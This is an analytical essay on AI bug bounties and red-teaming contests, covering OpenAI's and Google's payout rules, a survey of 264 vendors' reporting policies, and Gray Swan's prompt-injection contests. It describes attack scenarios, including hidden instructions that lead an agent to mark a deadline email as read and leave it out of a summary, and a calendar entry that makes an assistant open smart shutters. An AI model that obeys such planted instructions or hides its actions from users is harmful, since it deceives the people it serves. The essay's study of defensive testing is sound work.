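Some threshold makes practical sense. Agents behave partly at random, so someone who runs one often enough will eventually see it do something strange, even if an attacker couldn't cause it on purpose. OpenAI's staff then have to reproduce the behaviour. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing it at least once, and at five minutes per attempt they take 25 minutes. If it works 1% of the time, staff need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance, which takes 25 hours.

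Engineers also need hundreds of clean runs after a repair before they can be reasonably confident that they have fixed a flaw that appears in 1% of runs. A report that takes this much work may give them little idea of what to change.

Worthless reports can overwhelm a bounty program. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* says that curl, an open-source software project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable reports, some of them generated with AI. If OpenAI paid for any single bad run by an agent, people could leave agents running overnight and submit whatever went wrong.

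But OpenAI can automate much of the checking. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Running a credible attack 300 times takes little compute by comparison. Deciding which attacks are credible is harder, but OpenAI could pass some of that work to testers by asking for logs of every run, including the failures.

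The rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty, already accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show they weren't a fluke, according to the June essay. A hijack that works 1% of the time but has serious consequences might therefore qualify, though someone who had read only OpenAI's announcement would reasonably conclude that it didn't. OpenAI should state the exception in the announcement too, and a few published examples of accepted reports would make it much easier to use.

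The 50% threshold may exclude a growing share of the remaining flaws as models improve. In OpenAI's own test of strong, known prompt injections through search and function calls, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.910, where 1 is perfect. These averages could conceal a few attacks that always work, but developers will probably find and fix those first. More of the remaining attacks would then be intermittent ones that the threshold excludes.

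### The security bounty after November 2026

Security flaws can earn far more. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum award for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000. On 2 November 2026, it kept $100,000 as the maximum base award but raised the ordinary ranges below it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The ordinary base award for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now reach $30,000.

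OpenAI then multiplies the base award by up to three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The last bonus depends on the researcher's loyalty tier. OpenAI's headline figure of $171,925 implies that the top tier is worth another 1.15:

*$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925*

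OpenAI gave this figure as an illustration and had not paid it. Its other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for that flaw rises from $6,500 to $51,577, almost eight times as much, but the new figure is the $30,000 maximum with every bonus added. Without bonuses, the new maximum is about 4.6 times the old reward. Someone with no loyalty bonus who wrote an excellent report about an older feature could get at most $34,500.

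The loyalty bonus favours people who already know OpenAI's systems. It may keep good testers from leaving, but it does less to attract new ones. When Google raised its rewards, new testers supplied part of the increase in valuable reports. The bonus for report quality has a clearer purpose, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a flaw and see when an attacker could exploit it. That is also the best argument for asking that agent hijacks be reproducible.

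Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the security company Parameter found that a shared ChatGPT link could expose the private conversations of anyone who opened it. The flaw was in MathLive, an outside software library whose virtual keyboard for typing formulas accepted messages from other windows without properly checking where they came from. An attacker could use this to run code in the victim's session, read chats the victim had never shared, and act through the account.

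Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority three days later, and blocked the attack by 26 October. Parameter published the details on 28 October. It had received $5,000, which the software developer Simon Willison thought might be low given the possible damage.

The attack closely resembles OpenAI's one-click example, so Parameter's $5,000 award was roughly in line with the old reward of $6,500. OpenAI promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new ranges, and Parameter's was recent enough to qualify.

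### Why the safety bounty has paid so little

The payout records of the two public bounties differ enormously.

| Date | Security reports rewarded | Average security award | Safety reports rewarded | Average safety award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2023 | 50 | About $786 | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| March 2025 | 209 | No figure | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| Late March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over three months | 2 | $500 |
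| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | 6 | $250 over three months |

The 2023 figures come from The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, and the March 2025 count comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Quinn recorded both bounties a few days after the safety bounty launched, and the latest safety figures come from the June essay. No newer count seems to be available.

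Since $250 is also the minimum award, an average of $250 means every safety award in those three months was the minimum. If the first two awards averaged $500 and the next four were $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000. The essay dates the start of the programme to July 2025, eight months before the public launch. OpenAI therefore made the six awards over nearly a year if the essay's date is right, or over about three months if the programme began at the public launch. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI rewarded about 17 reports a month through its security bounty.

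The essay offers three explanations and presents robust systems as the most likely. GPT-5.4's score of 0.998 in OpenAI's test of known prompt injections through connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, gives this some support. But its score of 0.697 on the stronger attacks through search and function calls suggests there was still plenty to find when the bounty opened. Outsiders had also just found serious problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes a flaw, patched in February 2026, that combined prompt injection with covert web-address lookups to steal users' data.

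Another possibility is that too few people know about the bounty. This is plausible for ordinary users, who might stumble on a prompt injection and not know it could earn them money. It is less plausible for professional bug hunters, because more than 4,500 had signed up by mid-2023 for OpenAI's security bounty, which runs on the same platform. They may know about the safety bounty and prefer the better-paid one. For someone who values an hour at $50, a $250 award covers at most five hours of work, even if success is certain.

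The essay's harshest explanation is that OpenAI defines findings narrowly to save money. The Parameter case and Punto Informatico's comment that OpenAI's security rewards were low compared with competitors' suggest that the company underpaid for some serious flaws, but they don't show that it rejected valid safety reports. The awards are so small that rejecting reports would save OpenAI very little money, though it might save a good deal of staff time.

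The narrow scope probably explains more of the small number of safety awards than any of these. General jailbreaks don't qualify, hijacks that work unreliably must meet a high standard of proof, and flaws with a conventional software cause may go to the security team. The data leak that TechRadar describes could plausibly have qualified for either bounty. Some serious agent flaws may therefore be included in the security count. If so, the six safety awards are a poor measure of how safe OpenAI's agents are.

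The number of submissions would help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI received only a few dozen reports, low pay or poor publicity would be the likely cause. Hundreds of rejected reports would suggest strict rules or bad submissions, and reading a sample of the rejections could show which.

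## Bounties at Google, Microsoft and other developers

Google, like OpenAI, excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty. In October 2025 it launched an AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which took over the AI flaws previously covered by its bounty for abuse of Google products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the change in *How we're securing the AI frontier* and said that a single set of rules would make it clearer which AI flaws qualify.

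### What Google pays for

Google's reward depends on what an attacker could do and which product is affected. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace apps. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace apps. The last tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

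| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard) |
| Data exfiltration | Gets sensitive information out without the user's approval | $15,000 (flagship and standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Model theft | Copies a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants a convincing fake page on a Google site for other users to see | $5,000 |

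Google also accepts reports of lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of server features and persistent denial of service. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the maximum reward to $30,000, according to *Google*, heise online's article on the launch. Google doesn't seem to have changed these amounts since.

Prompt injection, which SecurityWeek lists among the exclusions, is excluded only as a technique by itself. In an example from heise online, an attacker uses a doctored calendar entry to make Google's AI open the victim's smart shutters. This prompt injection qualifies as a rogue action because it affects another person's property.

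Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for model theft, which looks very low for something as valuable as Gemini. Someone who reached the model by running code on Google's servers could probably claim much more, because Google says it will pay the highest reward available across its abuse and security tables.

Google restricts publication less than Anthropic or OpenAI do. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* summarises the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, testers must give Google reasonable notice and time to repair a flaw, but Google does not otherwise try to control what they disclose.

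Google will automatically publish reports to its main security bounty that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, according to its announcement *Expanding Transparency*. It will wait at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed, and researchers can propose edits or stay anonymous. The announcement doesn't mention the AI bounty.

In its first year of paying for reports of generative-AI flaws, which ended in autumn 2024, Google received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to change something, roughly the same rate as in Google's other bounty programs. At an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year. Google chose the participants, so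 their skill probably explains much of the difference. Google may also have paid more generously at the event, but it hasn't published enough detail to tell.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

In its review of the first year, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so eliminating them all may be impossible.

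The first reason is sound when a user tricks Gemini into writing a rude poem, but weak when a user gets help with a biological weapon, because all the potential victims are outside the session. Google's categories mostly cover attacks that harm another user or Google itself, and have no obvious place for a user who harms the public with the model's help.

It can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw in a model. Suppose one tester gets a forbidden answer by asking for a play and another by asking for a letter from a grandmother. In ordinary software, engineers can check whether one repair stops both attacks, but new training might stop a model from writing the play and only half of the letters. This is a problem largely because of the rule that only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. OpenAI avoids much of it in its private biology bounty by paying for a result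 on a fixed challenge, apparently to more than one finder. It might sometimes pay twice for the same trick, but it vets testers, which limits how many people can claim.

Google's third reason shows that a bounty can't remove every jailbreak. But a company can still learn how much work a dangerous jailbreak takes, and use the successful prompts to improve its safeguards. Even if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, the company can limit its spending by capping the number of rewards. If Google paid $25,000 for each of the first ten universal jailbreaks a year, it would spend $250,000, about 1.5% of the $17 million it paid across all its bounties in 2025.

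Google has since added a practical argument. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report harmful content through the feedback tools inside each product, because these record the model version and the user's context. Google has struggled to reproduce intermittent AI flaws even from well-written reports with video. This justifies collecting better records but not withholding payment, since Google could require testers to file through the feedback tool and then pay for the reports that meet a high standard.

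Google's earlier rules also sensibly excluded harmful answers that were already available online (Google, 2023). This would rule out most trivial jailbreaks, but it is harder to apply to weapons, where each fact may be public and the danger lies in having someone combine the facts and correct mistakes. Google would need experts to judge such cases.

Google's reasons justify keeping ordinary jailbreaks out of an open bounty that pays the first reporter, but they don't justify offering no reward for the small class of jailbreaks that could help someone cause mass harm. A restricted programme would suit that class better, since Google presumably doesn't want to invite the whole public to seek weapons advice. In 2024 it said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. Grants pay for careful work even when it ends in a null result, but they don't reward an outsider without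 a grant who finds a dangerous jailbreak.

### How 264 AI vendors handle reports

Most companies that sell AI products say less about AI flaws than Google does. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 vendors, from model developers to makers of data-science tools. The title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google explains there that a security flaw needs a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature and needs protections against large-scale exploitation.

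Piao and colleagues took their sample from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research company. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and standard security-contact files for reporting policies, and found 168. They sorted the policies' text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour.

Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, the share was 48%. The researchers extracted 422 passages from these 48 policies and coded them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 of the passages, with a kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then coded the rest. The team also used archived copies of policies to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

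About 40% of all the vendors ran a paid bounty and 16% accepted reports without paying. Another 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel at all. Piao and colleagues distinguish three positions, with some subdivisions:

| Position | Vendors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive: encourages AI reports and explains what counts | 9 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| Proactive: adds AI to the ordinary policy | 29 | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
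| Proactive: sends AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 | OpenAI, GitHub |
| Silent: has a policy that doesn't address AI | 115 | Huawei, Samsung, Cursor |
| Restrictive: has no reporting channel | 96 | Not applicable |
| Restrictive: refuses AI reports | 7 | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

The word "restrictive" is a little misleading, since 96 of the 103 vendors in that group haven't published any policy and only seven refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor was the first vendor in the sample to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from the bounty.

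A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study also couldn't include the terms of private bounties. The 18% is therefore the share of vendors that tell outsiders what to expect, and the share that would accept a serious report of an AI flaw is probably higher.

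Google is in the top group, "proactive", even though it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. The next table shows how often policies put some common flaws in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
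| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible. Vendors readily accept reports that fit an existing security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but are much less willing to accept reports about what the model says. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact, the most common reason given for excluding AI flaws. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and only two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

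Of the 33 bounties with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other security flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

About 67% of policies that mentioned AI included some form of legal safe harbour for testers, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The difference probably reflects more developed policies in general, since companies that mention AI also tend to give clearer scopes and response times.

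Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 319 reported incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. That gap doesn't prove that vendors should pay for such reports. The incidents come from a public database that relies heavily on press reports, and journalists hear about an offensive chatbot more easily than about a security hole that a company quietly repairs. A company may also need to measure bias across thousands of answers, and individual bounty reports are poorly suited to that.

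### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Piao and colleagues' quotations give some idea of how large developers differed as of August 2025. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, adds xAI and two Chinese companies. Both sources cover what counted as a finding in more detail than access, exact pay or publication. They are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's public safety bounty and Google's AI programme.

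Microsoft had the most detailed approach to severity. It published a separate table for rating AI flaws and defined some of them precisely, such as an input that reliably causes "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". It also revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to change how it evaluated and priced reports. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were the first to say explicitly that model extraction was in scope, seven years after researchers published the first such attack.

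Amazon added AI flaws to its ordinary bounty with less explanation. It treated hallucinations and similar problems as responsible-use issues with no clear effect on security, so a tester who got an Amazon model to give a dangerous answer would have had trouble showing that the flaw qualified.

Meta encouraged AI reports but limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as ways of extracting a model's training data. It excluded problems that testers couldn't consistently reproduce, and could reduce a payment if an attack gave only limited internal access. Piao and colleagues put Meta in the same group as Anthropic, but the two companies paid for very different findings. Under Meta's terms, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would not have earned a reward.

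In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable scheme at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, so outsiders had no advertised reward for finding a dangerous jailbreak in those companies' models. Huawei had a reporting policy, but it did not address AI. Any of these companies may have changed its terms since.

### What Google got for higher rewards

The best evidence on whether higher rewards bring better results comes from Google's main security bounty. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had access to its internal records from January 2023 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and anything connected with special events or grants, they studied 957 flaws reported by 487 people.

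Google had barely changed the rewards since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products stayed roughly the same. For comparison, the researchers used 367 flaws from Google's abuse and open-source bounties, whose rewards did not change.

They measured the response as an elasticity:

*elasticity = percentage change in flaws found per month ÷ percentage change in average reward paid*

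An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% increase in rewards comes with 10% more flaws.

| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

The response was strongest for the most sensitive products. Google had been receiving about one report of a flaw in these products every three months, and after the change it received three more a month. The estimated elasticity was 7.24, but this is very uncertain (95% interval 2.2 to 32.4) because there were so few reports before the change.

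Severity, which is measured separately from the importance of the product, had a much lower elasticity. Reports of high or critical severity rose by 55%, while the average reward for them more than tripled. The mix of severities also changed less clearly than the mix of products. Google therefore seems to have bought more attention to its most sensitive products and more excellent reports, but only a modest increase in reports of severe flaws.

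Monthly spending, estimated by multiplying the number of flaws found by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 before the change to $202,000 afterward. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in flaws found, each additional flaw cost about $11,500, and each additional flaw of high or critical severity cost about $17,000. Much of that money went to people for flaws they might have reported anyway. Even so, $17,000 could be worth paying if a criminal would otherwise find the flaw first.

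Whether the rewards caused the increase is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond any existing trend. The jump was statistically significant for the most sensitive products, but not for high-severity flaws or for the total. The two comparison bounties showed no significant increase in any kind of flaw, which supports the idea that the rewards had an effect. But Google split off a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention of its own. When the researchers excluded all cloud flaws, the increase in valuable reports remained but the increase in the total disappeared.

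The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but the best of them found more in their first six months, and the increase wasn't due to one exceptional person. None of these highly productive newcomers had come from another Google bounty, though some may have come from other companies' programmes. As veterans shifted toward the most sensitive products, the share of reports about ordinary Google products fell by about half.

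Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two types of tester. Professionals respond to pay by changing what they look for or which company's products they test. Incidental testers come across a flaw while using a product, and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Doubling a large reward attracts few more incidental testers.

### From software flaws to jailbreaks

The distinction between professionals and incidental testers probably also applies to model safety. A few unusually skilled people produced the winning entries in Anthropic's public demonstration. A higher reward could persuade more people like them to spend a week on a model, but it probably wouldn't make an ordinary user more likely to notice a dangerous jailbreak. A simple form and a modest guaranteed payment might work better for ordinary users.

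Raising rewards only for certain kinds of flaws also makes sense for AI safety bounties. A company that wants outsiders to report universal jailbreaks for biological weapons should pay much more for those than for minor failures, as Anthropic does, though testers may then neglect harms the company hasn't thought to offer a reward for.

The elasticities themselves don't carry over. Suppose OpenAI would receive two universal jailbreaks a year at $25,000 each. If it doubled the reward, it could expect 2.4 a year with an elasticity of 0.2, or about 4.7 with an elasticity of 1.34, which would cost almost twice as much. With so few jailbreaks, OpenAI would need years of data to tell which elasticity was right.

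Entry rules could also weaken the response to higher rewards. Google's bounty was open, so a skilled newcomer could see the higher reward and start work. Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants, so they may turn away the people a higher reward attracts or take too long to admit them. To find some jailbreaks, a person must also know enough biology to recognise a useful answer, and few professional bug hunters do.

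A more basic difference is that Google counted distinct flaws that its engineers could assign to a product team, whereas paid jailbreak reports may describe variations on one technique. Blocking one jailbreak can leave similar ones working, so the number of paid reports could rise while the model becomes hardly any safer. Companies would learn more by measuring how much longer a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak after each repair.

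Even for software, the 2024 results may already be out of date. Wang and colleagues chose that period partly because AI tools had not yet changed bug hunting. Google now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because of a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027.

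Google has also cut many rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, some to a tenth of what they were, according to SecurityWeek. It still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome and expects its total payments to rise in 2026. This is roughly what we would expect if AI had made common flaws easy to find but the hardest attacks were still rare.

The same could happen with jailbreaks. If an automated attacker can try thousands of prompts overnight, a high reward for any success will attract many near-identical reports. A fixed set of questions with automatic marking would keep these reports easy to check, which gives companies another reason to pay for results on a defined challenge. But the attacking systems might learn to satisfy the marking scheme without producing anything dangerous, as some human testers did in Anthropic's 2024 round.

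## Prize contests run by outside organisations

In a prize contest, the organiser fixes the prize money and the deadline in advance, ranks entrants on a leaderboard and pays the best of them, whereas a bounty pays for any report that meets a set standard. Entrants often attack several companies' models in the same contest, which lets the organiser compare how well the models resist attacks.

Sponsors know the cost from the start, and they usually award the money even if nobody finds a serious flaw. An entrant's reward depends partly on what other entrants find, so a good attack can earn very little if theirs are better.

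### Gray Swan's Arena

The main example is the Arena, a platform where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. It is run by Gray Swan, a security company that two Carnegie Mellon professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, created in 2023, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The Arena's first contest opened in September 2024 with $40,000 in prizes. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian invited entrants to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible, and promised winners priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan.

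Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that open models from Chinese developers often failed within minutes in that first contest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, but skilled entrants could usually do it within about a day.

Under the mid-2025 rules, almost any adult could enter, apart from people in five countries including Russia and Iran. Entrants had to write their attacks by hand and give Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use them. They couldn't share a jailbreak until Gray Swan had awarded all the prizes, but could generally discuss it afterwards. Anthropic's bounty, by contrast, requires participants to get permission before revealing a jailbreak, even one that no longer works.

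Most entrants earn little. In October 2025, Gray Swan listed nine contests that had awarded about $350,000 in total. The top earner had made $10,870, and the top 15 had won about 31% of the money. Forbes interviewed a security engineer who had made $10,000 in nearly a year from more than 1,000 challenges, which is less than $10 per challenge.

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, on prompt injection. According to Kahn, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the open-weight model developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in real use.

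No results seem to be public as of early December, which isn't unusual. Gray Swan (2025) took about a month to release even brief results of its spring 2025 contest, and the analysis of its late-2025 contest appeared in March 2026.

Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Participants there are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. Gray Swan recruits for such work through its public contests, inviting top performers to join paid testing projects.

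### Two published analyses

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |

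*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first of these contests. Entrants attacked agents that had simulated tools and explicit rules. One agent, for example, was a medical clerk that must never reveal one patient's records to another. Gray Swan hid the models' names. Automated judges scored each attack, and government experts could review appeals.

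Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario. Entrants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, but in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. These rates are per session, so they aren't comparable with the attempts in the table.

Zou, Lin and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With a single attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

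The second contest set a harder task. Entrants could attack only through hidden instructions, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal what had happened (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the entrant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

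Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Entrants successfully attacked Gemini in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 that counted towards the results. Capability again explained little of the difference between models. Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

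Company bounties can't show whose safeguards are stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI set different questions for different testers under different rules. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, points out that a fixed set of test attacks soon goes out of date, which is another reason to hold contests.

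The comparison still has flaws. Gray Swan switched off extended reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, so the percentages describe models without those filters rather than the products customers use. Fredrikson told Kahn that all models on the public Arena now have safeguards, so the 2026 results should be closer to real use.

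Entrants could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

### Attacks that work on several companies' models

A contest with many models can also show whether attacks that work on one company's model work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

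In the spring 2025 contest, too, attacks on stronger models were more likely to work on other models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou put the share of attacks that carried over to other models at 15% to 50%.

An attack that works on the strongest model should therefore worry every developer. But Gray Swan gives each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. OpenAI may never see the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, even though at least 44% of them worked on each OpenAI model in the test. The British and American government institutes receive the full data, and Gray Swan will test a model against the whole collection on request.

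Caution is reasonable because a leaked file of working attacks would endanger the users of many products. Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model. Still, it could give every participating developer the few attacks that work on the most models, perhaps after the company whose model first failed has had time to respond.

### Thousands of attacks, far fewer ideas

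The totals overstate how many different weaknesses entrants found. In the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so it counted 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one entrant separately. Together these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but they amount to a single important discovery.

Successful attempts against each model rose roughly in line with total attempts until the contest ended. If each success exposed a new weakness, this would suggest that entrants had found only a small share of the weaknesses. However, reusing a few good templates could produce much the same pattern.

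The prizes encourage entrants to reuse techniques. The spring 2025 contest rewarded speed, the number of successful attacks and the first success against a model. Entrants with a working technique could often earn more by applying it everywhere than by looking for another. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a smaller contest, with 621 participants and a $10,000 pool, that gave bonus points for levels few other teams had solved. The bonus gives entrants more reason to work on difficult defences, though it doesn't directly reward new methods.

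Variety matters because developers train their models on successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The highest hijack rate was 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the other copy.

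The researchers think the larger collection contained too many rewordings of the same few tricks. They used only 40 tasks, all chosen because an unprotected model had already failed them, but they saw the same pattern in three of four setups. A company that trained on raw contest data could have the same problem, so organisers should report the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of successes.

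### What a three-week contest misses

If a contestant finds that an agent can cause harm in a way the organiser's scenarios don't cover, they can't enter the finding on a leaderboard.

The format can also exclude whole kinds of attack. In the late-2025 contest, the attacker got one chance to plant instructions and couldn't respond to what the agent did next. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single messages succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time and against Claude Opus 4.6 3.6% of the time. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 24.7% and 16.2%, so GPT-5.4, which had looked safer, became the more vulnerable of the two. Cisco tested different attacks from Gray Swan's, but its results suggest that a ranking from a single-turn contest may not hold when attackers can keep trying.

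Three weeks is long enough for the 50 hours that winners of Anthropic's public demonstration needed on average, but too short for projects that take months, which prizes for speed also discourage. Specialists' better understanding may also earn them no extra points. A program can easily check whether an agent made a forbidden purchase, but an automatic judge is much less reliable at assessing whether advice about growing a pathogen would work.

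Some people with strong attacks will also keep them out of contests. The late-2025 prize pool came to about $4.60 per successful attack, whereas Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for a prompt injection that changes a victim's account or data. Someone whose attack would qualify for that bounty has little reason to reveal it on the Arena first, and a criminal who wants to use the attack has even less reason to reveal it.

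### A smaller pool of able testers

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. But attacking an agent takes more expertise, because it often means setting up a technical environment and planting material where the agent will find it.

The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, measured by participation in its Discord channel. Fredrikson said the number hadn't fallen, but would have without a lot of work to keep people engaged. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) reported more than 23,000 red-teamers. The two figures probably count different things, and neither measures how many people can still break a leading model.

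Attendance is weak evidence too. The number of entrants fell from almost 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 late that year, but the later contest was shorter and offered less than a quarter of the money. Few people produce the best work, so losing a handful of them could weaken a contest more than losing thousands of occasional entrants. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of widely effective attacks, four of which each came from a single person.

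Gray Swan has added beginner challenges and training certificates to the new Arena. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

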